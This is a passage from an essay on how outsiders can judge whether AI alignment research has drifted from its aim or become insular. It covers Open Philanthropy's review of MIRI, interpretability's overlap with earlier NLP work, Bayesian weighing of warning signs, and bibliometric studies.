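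The paper did well, as one would expect of work written for an established discipline in its own terms. Kumar was at the University of Cambridge, and a conference on theorem proving had already published the paper, so it was as much a university's work as a nonprofit's. But the favourable verdict came from a single external reviewer, and the advisers remained unconvinced that the paper would make AI safer, despite the discipline's approval.

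### The dispute over which papers MIRI sent

After the verdict, a commenter called Gregory wrote that MIRI had made a surprising mistake by not sending the papers that academics would rate most highly. Everyone knew that outsiders doubted the technical quality of its work, he wrote. Soares answered that MIRI had sent what it considered its most important results, and that some of the papers were badly suited to external review.

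Soares regarded *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence* as two parts of one result. The method in the first respects logical relations, so two claims that cannot both be true never get probabilities that add up to more than 1. The method in the second learns from patterns, so after seeing enough digits of π, it should assign equal probability to a 3 and a 5 at some distant decimal place. MIRI had found that the simplest ways of doing these two things were incompatible. That discovery interested Soares far more than either proof, and he admitted that the proof in *Asymptotic Convergence* had taken less than a week.

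MIRI had also offered a paper on the "grain of truth" problem in game theory. Players who learn about each other need to include each other's real strategies among the possibilities they consider, which is difficult if each player's strategy depends on reasoning about the others. Soares thought this paper had at least a 40% chance of a good external review, but the funder left it out because it did not meet other criteria. Cotton-Barratt guessed that the funder had excluded a related paper because an adviser had co-written it. Soares said that if he had been trying to impress reviewers, he might have chosen the grain-of-truth paper and Andrew Critch's work on Löb's theorem.

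He blamed a misunderstanding, which left each side surprised by the other. When he gave *Asymptotic Convergence* an 8% chance of a good external review, he meant to warn the funder that the paper was poor evidence of MIRI's ability. The funder's staff thought he was discounting only the external reviews, and they gave the advisers' opinions considerable weight.

Of the omitted papers, the grain-of-truth paper appeared at UAI, a leading AI conference, in 2016, and Critch's appeared in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019. The comparison with a graduate student is therefore a reasonable summary of the work the reviewers read, but it probably undervalues MIRI's theory as a whole. The dispute matters less for judging the work's relevance, because the advisers and Dewey considered the whole agenda, not just the selected papers.

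### Who was in a position to judge relevance

Christiano had thought about these topics longer than the other advisers and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. Open Philanthropy suggested that he might understand the alignment problem more deeply and see better how MIRI's work could help. A sceptic could instead attribute his optimism to his closeness to MIRI, since he had collaborated with it and people who spend years talking to a group can come to share its sense of what matters.

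These explanations are hard to separate, because few people outside that community had spent years on alignment by 2016. But people close to MIRI did not always agree with it. According to the review extracts that Soares published, one adviser doubted that MIRI's problem with self-reference was a real obstacle and cited an argument by Christiano in support. Dewey, who had also worked with MIRI, remained unconvinced after his 100 hours of study.

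Soares accepted some of the blame for that. He said he had assumed Dewey understood his explanations until Dewey's write-up, midway through the process, revealed many misunderstandings. Gregory found this answer worrying. He wrote that if a sympathetic expert could not grasp the value of the research after so much effort, MIRI looked more like "a mystical tradition than a research group".

#### Dewey's assessment

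Dewey published his own view in 2017. He agreed with MIRI that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfactory and that some mistakes in the design of an advanced AI could be catastrophic. He mainly doubted whether a complete mathematical account of good reasoning would apply to the systems people were likely to build.

He could not find a case where anyone had used such an account to design a real AI system or fix its problems. AIXI, the mathematical description of an ideal learning agent, was very close to MIRI's kind of theory. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but he thought this was a much weaker benefit than the one MIRI hoped for.

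Dewey thought that if agent foundations became a mature theory and little other alignment research was done, there was about a 20% chance it would significantly help people build safe AI. He lowered this to 10% once he allowed for other research. His preferred alternative was to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. He argued that a system would be unlikely to reach a very harmful decision if people would endorse every step in its reasoning. He still wanted someone to fund MIRI's approach, because few others would pursue it, and he thought MIRI was about the right size.

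Dewey also counted the approach's small number of supporters among AI researchers as evidence against it. He thought this was only partly because academics were put off by an unfamiliar organisation with an unusual way of writing. The external reviewers had described the papers accurately and sometimes praised them, which would be unlikely if they were simply prejudiced. Academics had also taken up other problems that MIRI had proposed, such as how to build an AI that accepts correction.

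Yet he accepted that defence for MIRI's decision theory, which he considered a very significant advance even though it had few supporters in philosophy. He relied mostly on conversations with a very small number of philosophers who had evaluated it seriously, and partly on the absence of good objections. Wolfgang Schwarz and Will MacAskill published their objections in the following two years, which weakens this example but doesn't affect his argument about AI researchers.

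Soares replied that AIXI was a poor precedent because it mostly combined ideas the field already used. He preferred to compare MIRI's aims with the work of Shannon, Turing and Bayes. He also gave an example of a small early decision that caused lasting trouble. In the early 1970s, the designers of the C programming language marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and programmers were still dealing with the resulting security flaws decades later.

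### Logical induction and the second grant

MIRI was already discussing logical induction publicly when the funder published its review in September 2016. The method grew out of attempts to combine the advantages of *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence*. It uses a market in which prices stand for probabilities. A trader could exploit prices that ignored a logical relation or a pattern in the digits of π, so prices that no such trader can exploit have to reflect both.

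In 2017, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years for general support. That was $1.25 million a year, two and a half times the earlier grant, and Open Philanthropy now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. The main new evidence for the larger grant was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation in the field and an interest in AI safety. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody of comparable standing who was as enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work.

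The review did not settle whether MIRI's research was relevant. Open Philanthropy said that its advisers' opinions, on balance, still left it sceptical of the research's value, but it was now more confident that the research had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable. It was also less worried than in 2016 that a large grant would look like a strong endorsement, because it had since funded several other groups.

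Gregory had bet $1,000 that the funder's next review of MIRI would not be more favourable. He lost, and the winner directed the money to MIRI.

Another critic was less good-humoured. In a 2018 comment under Cotton-Barratt's post, she objected that the much larger grant came with a much shorter explanation, and that no journal had published the logical induction paper. She asked the funder about its criteria and quoted the reply, which said it did not have permission to share the reviewer's identity or reasoning. She wanted a panel of experts instead of one anonymous reviewer. (She also claimed that MIRI had published nothing in a prestigious AI conference since 2015, which overlooked the paper at UAI.)

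Her complaint about the single reviewer is strong, because a funder that consults enough people will eventually find an enthusiast. If one outstanding researcher in twenty would admire a paper regardless of its merits, a funder that consulted ten of them would have about a 40% chance of finding at least one admirer. The funder did not say how many people it had consulted, and without the reviewer's reasons, nobody else can tell whether the praise was for the mathematics or for its likely use in alignment.

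### MIRI's later course

Open Philanthropy said in 2016 that it would probably reassess MIRI in more depth after two years. In 2018 MIRI decided to keep most new results private, which made outside review harder. By 2024 it had turned from agent foundations to communications and policy.

AI has advanced since 2016 mainly through deep learning, where the advisers thought MIRI's theory was least likely to help. When MIRI's leaders parted with their theorists because time seemed too short, they moved closer to the advisers' practical conclusion without necessarily accepting their reasons. The advisers had mostly doubted that solving MIRI's problems was crucial, while the leaders could still think the theory was needed but would arrive too late.

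By 2025, MIRI was asking donors to judge it on different work. Yudkowsky and Soares had published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for the general public about the danger of advanced AI. In the discussion of that year's fundraiser, MIRI cited the book and its publicity as some evidence that it could succeed at something it had never tried.

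## How an outsider can tell which risk has materialised

Insularity can also develop in a small academic subfield, so an outsider can't tell which risk to look for just from whether a theorist works at a university or a nonprofit. If thirty people write all the papers on a topic, editors will send each new paper to some of those thirty, because nobody else knows the literature, and a mistake they all share will pass review every time.

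Refereed research on language models has a divide of this kind. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, describes two groups that build programs to score the text a model produces. One builds reward models, whose scores guide the model's training, and the other builds evaluation metrics, which developers use to judge how good the model's output is. Gehrmann found that the groups use different terms for the same methods and repeat each other's mistakes.

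Nonprofits can drift, too, although their staff may have no discipline to please.

### Drift toward what funders reward

A theorist at a nonprofit may never face a referee, but her grant may come up for renewal every year. If the donor can't follow her proofs, he will look for signs of progress he can recognise, such as an experiment on a current model or a topic that excites other donors. If she gradually changes her problem to produce those signs, the result is funder-driven drift, which works like disciplinary drift with donors in place of referees. A forum could have a similar effect without paying anyone, because regular authors soon learn which subjects attract votes.

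Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, suspects that funders have had this effect on mechanistic interpretability. According to *Transformer*, he called the surge of interest in the field "misguided" and attributed it to the leaders of the AI company Anthropic and associated grantmakers. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes the same pressure inside universities. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had studied the internals of language models for years before a second community, with close ties to alignment, began calling such work "mechanistic". Many of the NLP researchers then adopted the word. Among the reasons the paper gives are that students need advisors and funders need grant recipients.

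The two communities already used similar methods, though, so many of these researchers may have changed how they describe their work more than what they study. To tell whether the money caused drift, a donor would have to compare what they studied before and after the funding.

Some evidence suggests that funding does not usually come before research. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a 2026 forum post, uses a hand-collected table of 323 events in the field's history. By its author's keyword count, preprints on mechanistic interpretability rose from about 34 in 2020 to 657 in 2025. The author estimates that this interest was about 37 times what one would expect from the roughly $1 million in recorded grants. In AI governance, by contrast, the money came before the publications. But the $1 million is probably too low, since Saphra and Wiegreffe write that charities close to effective altruism have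 given millions for interpretability research. The figure also leaves out the salaries that companies pay their own researchers.

The same post claims that agent foundations faded after 2021 because abstract theory stopped convincing donors. The dates fit this explanation but don't prove it. MIRI, the programme's main home, was well funded in 2020, and its leaders later said they had parted with their theorists because of a shortage of time. If donors were responsible, they seem to have acted by funding other people's work, which would be selection, because the theorists who remained could have kept working on the same problem.

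### Relevance and openness to correction

Work has drifted if its results would no longer help with the problem it began with, and it is insular if competent outsiders cannot correct it when it is wrong. The same work can show either risk, both or neither.

| | Outsiders can correct the work | Outsiders cannot correct it |
|---|---|---|
| **Relevant to the original problem** | Elliott Thornley's theorems on shutdown | The private project that MIRI's leaders lost hope in by 2020 |
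| **Less relevant than at the start** | Defences against tiny changes to images | The invented papers on the dishonest adviser, if their few authors refereed only each other |

Thornley kept to the original problem and submitted his work to philosophers who had no stake in alignment. The researchers who studied tiny changes to images broke each other's defences in public, but their work still lost its connection with security.

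The only reason to count MIRI's private project as relevant to alignment is its aim, and outsiders can't check whether the research served that aim. Insularity can therefore hide drift, so outsiders should treat any opinion about a closed group's relevance as tentative.

The example of the last combination is invented because a real one would need evidence on both counts, and no case in alignment theory clearly has it. The example is still plausible, because if everyone able to referee a fourth paper about the adviser had built a career on the third paper's assumptions, probably nobody would ask about tampering again.

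A donor could help a closed but relevant project by paying outsiders to review it. Paying for more review would have done little for the image researchers, who already had their referees' approval and needed a reason to change the problem they were working on.

### Signs of drift

An outsider can begin by crossing out every sentence in a paper that mentions alignment. If no definition or assumption then looks out of place, the alignment problem probably had little influence on the work. After these cuts, the third paper about the adviser would read as a good paper about inspectors with limited time, and nothing in it requires an adviser more capable than its overseer.

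But authors themselves sometimes leave out the motivation, as Fallenstein and Kumar did in their theorem-prover paper. So the outsider should also ask whether the authors would have chosen different definitions if they had cared only about their discipline's usual question.

A series of papers gives better evidence than a single one. An outsider can list what each paper's model leaves out, then check whether later papers put any of it back. The series about the adviser never brings tampering back, whereas later papers on the off switch restored some of what the first had left out. A theorist may reasonably leave the worst omission until last if she needs the easier results first. If she said early on which omission she meant to repair, a reader can check whether she tried.

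It is also a bad sign if nobody in a group can name the alignment question their work would answer if it succeeded. ARC's theorists can name theirs, which is how to estimate the risk of very rare failures. An outsider could ask two members separately what the question is and compare their answers. In a pre-paradigmatic field, "we are looking for the right concepts" may be an honest reply, and it was a reasonable one for much of agent foundations. But someone who gives it should be able to describe a result that would make them abandon the search, and the reply becomes less satisfactory each year they don't find those concepts.

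### Signs of insularity

A competent outsider who makes an honest effort should be able to restate a group's main claim in a way the group accepts. If several have tried and failed, the group may be relying on ideas its members have discussed but not written down. Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy still misunderstood many things about MIRI's work well into a long study of it. But the cause may instead be a hard subject, bad writing, or an outsider with the wrong training. One way to tell is to see whether someone who learned the idea from the group can teach it to a stranger. The natural abstractions project did fairly well, since three researchers from outside it restated its claims precisely.

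Errors that survive for years until a newcomer finds them are more worrying. Thornley corrected the claim about coherence theorems roughly sixteen years after the publication of the paper he traced it to. This too can happen innocently, since the field had very few people for most of that time, and newcomers often check what others take for granted because they are still learning it. An outsider also sees a biased sample of errors, because the mistakes that colleagues catch in drafts leave no public trace. How people respond to a correction is more informative, and in this case the best reply began by conceding the point.

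#### When a group rebuilds known results

The clearest complaint about rebuilding existing work comes from interpretability. In activation patching, a researcher copies internal values from one run of a neural network into another and sees how the output changes. A popular 2022 guide by Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in the mechanistic community, credited the technique to a 2022 paper. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that two groups had already applied it to neural networks in 2020.

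Researchers who miss earlier work can also miss the problems it uncovered. NLP researchers spent years on probing, which involves training a small classifier to read some property, such as a word's grammatical role, from a network's internal values. They found that, without proper controls, many probes seemed to extract more information from random values than from a trained network. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, many of the objections to probing also apply to newer methods in the mechanistic community.

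*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) records the newcomers' reply that detailed mechanistic explanations gave deeper insight into a model's behaviour than the older work had. The overlap also has an innocent explanation. Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 for research on image models, where the approach was new. It began to look familiar only after he and his colleagues moved on to language models. Until mid-2023, the community shared most of its results on forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops, so many NLP researchers didn't know about them. The newcomers may have taken this silence for lack of interest. In Nguyen's terms, each side was in a bubble that left out the other.

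Researchers in ordinary disciplines can also forget older results, even when no forum or nonprofit is involved. *From Insights to Actions* (2024) cites a study which found that most of the papers NLP researchers cite are no more than five years old.

#### When the reply is that the critic lacks context

Members of a group may answer a criticism by saying that the critic doesn't know the background, and often they are right. A philosopher who attacks a 2017 paper may have missed the version that fixed the problem. An outsider can check whether the reply also supplies the missing background in a form the critic could test. Nate Soares did this when he answered one of MIRI's reviewers with a counterexample that any specialist could check. The forum participant who answered "I don't believe you" gave nobody anything to check. An outsider can also look for critics who spent months learning the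 background and see whether they got better answers.

### How much a sign should change an opinion

Each of these signs can have an innocent cause, so an outsider has to compare how often it appears when things have gone wrong with how often it appears when they haven't. Bayes' rule turns this comparison into a revised probability. Let p be the probability, before seeing the evidence, that a group has made real progress. After seeing evidence E, the probability becomes

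p × P(E if progress) ÷ [p × P(E if progress) + (1 − p) × P(E if none)].

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a donor thinks there is a 50% chance the group is making real progress, and then receives lukewarm reviews of its papers. If the probability of lukewarm reviews is 0.6 given real progress and 0.7 given none, the donor's new estimate is 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.35), or about 46%. The estimate barely changes because lukewarm reviews were about equally likely either way.

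Now suppose a reviewer finds an error in the main result and the authors confirm it. If this would happen with probability 0.1 given real progress and 0.4 given none, the donor's probability of real progress falls to 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.20), or 20%.

| Evidence (invented numbers) | Probability if there is progress | Probability if there is none | Donor's 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lukewarm reviews | 0.6 | 0.7 | 46% |
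| Confirmed error in the main result | 0.1 | 0.4 | 20% |
| Thorough search finds no error | 0.9 | 0.6 | 60% |

With these numbers, about nine sets of lukewarm reviews would lower the donor's opinion as much as one confirmed error does, provided the sets are independent. If every reviewer struggled with the same bad writing, the donor would learn little more from nine sets than from one. The signs of insularity can also share a cause. When an author writes unclearly, outsiders can't restate the claim, reviewers are unimpressed and people complain about missing context. A donor who counts these as three separate pieces of evidence will be much too confident.

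A warning sign is weaker evidence when it often has an innocent cause. Suppose that 80% of insular groups rebuild known results, and that an outsider starts out thinking a group is 50% likely to be insular. If only 20% of open groups rebuild known results, finding a rebuilt result raises that probability to 80%. If 60% of open groups do, it rises only to about 57%. Gehrmann's case and the history of interpretability suggest that rebuilding is fairly common in refereed research, so 57% may be closer to the truth, but nobody has a good estimate of how often either kind of group does it.

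The evidence also has to bear on the risk in question. A confirmed error counts against a result's technical quality, but a quick public correction is evidence of openness. If open groups would correct an error promptly 80% of the time and insular ones 30%, a prompt correction lowers the probability that a group is insular from 50% to about 27%. Neither the error nor the correction is much evidence about drift, because a theorem can be correct and still address the wrong problem.

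### What bibliometric studies can measure

Bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, could in principle supply some of the missing rates. Gehrmann made the most direct measurement of whether researchers in two fields read each other's work. He took up to 300 papers a year from each field for 2021 to 2025, with about 10,000 references a year per field, and searched the titles and abstracts of the cited papers for words that indicate the field, such as "metric" and "reward". Fewer than 10% of references went from one field to the other, while almost 40% of the references in papers on reward models went to other work on reward models.

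A keyword is a crude way to tell which field a paper belongs to, and a low percentage is hard to interpret alone, since a small field will receive few citations however open its neighbours are. Gehrmann therefore also tested whether the separation had done any harm. One team had built a benchmark that asked reward models to pick the translation people preferred, and had concluded from the hard cases that the field needed more sophisticated methods. They had not tried any metric designed for translation. Gehrmann ran a small, three-year-old one, which scored 86 on translations from English into Chinese, against 80 for GPT-4o, a far larger language model. On translations from Chinese into English it scored only 59, against 77 for GPT-4o. So the neglected work would have helped with part of the problem. This is stronger evidence of harmful insularity than any citation count, and someone could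 test a theorem in the same way by asking whether an older result already implies it.

#### Co-authorship

Most recent studies of AI safety measure who writes with whom. Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship because citations are a noisy measure of influence. They concluded that the connection between safety and ethics research is fragile. They reported that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between researchers in the two fields, and that removing the 100 best-connected people eliminates these links.

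Their own checks weaken this conclusion. When they randomly shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels, the top 1% still lay on 52.9% of the paths, and removing 100 people again reduced the figure to zero. Most of the concentration therefore arises because a few people write with a great many others. A more convincing measure is the share of pairs, each made up of one safety and one ethics researcher, that are linked by a chain of at most five co-authorships. That share is 16.9%, against 21.5% when the labels are random, so the two fields are moderately further apart than chance would make them.

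*What holds AI safety together*, a forum post by social science PhD students, gives almost the opposite impression. They mapped 200 papers by 1,815 authors at 363 institutions, about 95% of which belonged to a single connected network. Institutions showed little preference for working with their own type, scoring 0.087 on a scale where 0 means no preference and 1 means they work only with their own type. The leading AI companies produced the most papers but were less central than elite universities, and the students judged the companies more insular than either universities or nonprofits.

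The students hand-picked 200 papers to represent what people in the field regard as its canon, and readers objected that this was too few. One reader pointed out that the training programme MATS alone had contributed to about 185 papers. Such programmes borrow mentors from other institutions, which could make universities look more central than they are.

The two studies can both be right, because Roytburg and Miller divided people by subject, while the students divided institutions by type. A community can be open across one of these divisions and closed across the other. Neither study examines alignment theory separately, as we need to here. Roytburg and Miller also left out preprints and forum posts, where much of the theory appears.

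#### Checklists, vocabulary and references

An outsider can also score papers against a checklist. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, coded ten alignment papers for five good practices. Nine of the ten discussed their limitations properly, and four reported worst-case or adversarial results. None cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its central claim. With so few papers, the true share that cite such a check could be as high as 28%.

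Zero out of ten is less damning than it sounds, because a new paper has seldom been out long enough for anyone to replicate its result. Looking for replications a few years later would be fairer. Navaie coded the papers alone and had no comparison group from ordinary machine learning, so the result can't show that alignment is worse than neighbouring fields. None of the four areas he sampled was theory. He plans a larger study of at least 30 papers, with a second coder.

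Other studies compare vocabulary. *Whose Safety?* (2026) examines 69,290 abstracts from ten venues, partly to see whether authors describe harm to people in the language of safety or of ethics. Comparing vocabulary can show that two groups use different words, but not whether they read each other.

For alignment theory, the most useful study would probably count how often forum posts cite work in decision theory, logic and statistics, and how often papers in those subjects cite the forums. *A Tale of Two Communities* (2024) used this kind of method to trace academic references on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, and found that over 30% were to papers on AI. Researchers could also derive the groups from the citations instead of choosing them in advance, as CSET, a Georgetown research centre, did in an earlier map of the field, *Exploring Clusters of Research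 in Three Areas of AI Safety*. But there are only a few dozen theorists, so two or three prolific authors could determine the result.

A citation also counts the same whether it is meant as criticism, praise or politeness. The PhD students gave this as one reason for leaving citations out of their study. *From Insights to Actions* addresses the problem by combining citation statistics with a survey of researchers.

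A worse difficulty is that research may drift and still have a healthy citation count. The third paper about the dishonest adviser would cite plenty of game theory, and game theorists might cite it in return. Those citations would correctly show that the paper was open to another field, but not that its authors had stopped addressing the original question. Bibliometrics may help to detect insularity, but somebody has to read the papers to detect drift.

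### What to check in ten hours or a hundred

Few outsiders will read many papers, and a donor, a student and a hiring committee need to know different things.

| | In ten hours | In a hundred hours |
|---|---|---|
| **Donor** | Read one main result, the best criticism of it and the reply. Ask two unconnected specialists whether the result is correct and new. | Pay for several reviews, with separate questions about technical quality and relevance. List the assumptions in five years of papers. |
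| **Student** | Write down the group's main claim and ask a member to correct it. Find out what recent students went on to study. | Work through one proof completely and report any gap. Present the result to a seminar in a neighbouring field. |
| **Hiring committee** | Read an early and a recent paper by the candidate. Ask which assumptions a dangerous AI system would violate. | Hold a seminar on the candidate's subfield, with speakers from inside and outside it, before creating a post. |

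An outsider with ten hours can find out whether a group has answered its critics, but can rarely decide who is right. Someone starting from nothing could use the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, which lists standing criticisms of the agendas it covers. The links are worth checking, because one reader reported that a criticism listed in the review had only a placeholder for a web address.

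A donor with a hundred hours should still restate the claim to the researchers within the first ten. Dewey and MIRI might both have saved time that way. The donor should also write down what each possible finding would imply before looking for it. Otherwise it is easy to decide afterwards that lukewarm reviews were damning, or that an error was one anyone could make. Checking for funder-driven drift is more awkward because the donor may be the cause. One way is to have someone else ask grantees what they would work on if the money were guaranteed for five years.

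Students are better placed than they may think to see how a group handles correction, because as newcomers they have to check things that everyone else takes for granted. If a student reports a gap in a proof and the supervisor thanks them and fixes it, that is better evidence than a general assurance that criticism is welcome. Reporting a gap carries a risk for students that donors don't face, since the same supervisor may later write their reference. It is safer to start by asking how the group dealt with the last mistake somebody found.

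A student can look for drift in what a department's earlier students went on to study. If most began with alignment questions and now work on the discipline's standard ones, the department may have rewarded the change. But those students may also have learned that their first questions were bad, or taken the only jobs they could get, so the student should ask them why they switched.

Hiring committees know how to judge technical quality but are less used to judging relevance, and in a small subfield the obvious referees will be the candidate's collaborators and friends. A committee could ask for one letter from an alignment theorist in a rival programme on whether the problem matters, and another from a specialist in the discipline who has never worked on alignment on whether the result is new. If the two disagree about the candidate's value, the committee should find out whether they disagree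 about the proofs or about the purpose of the work before it averages their opinions.
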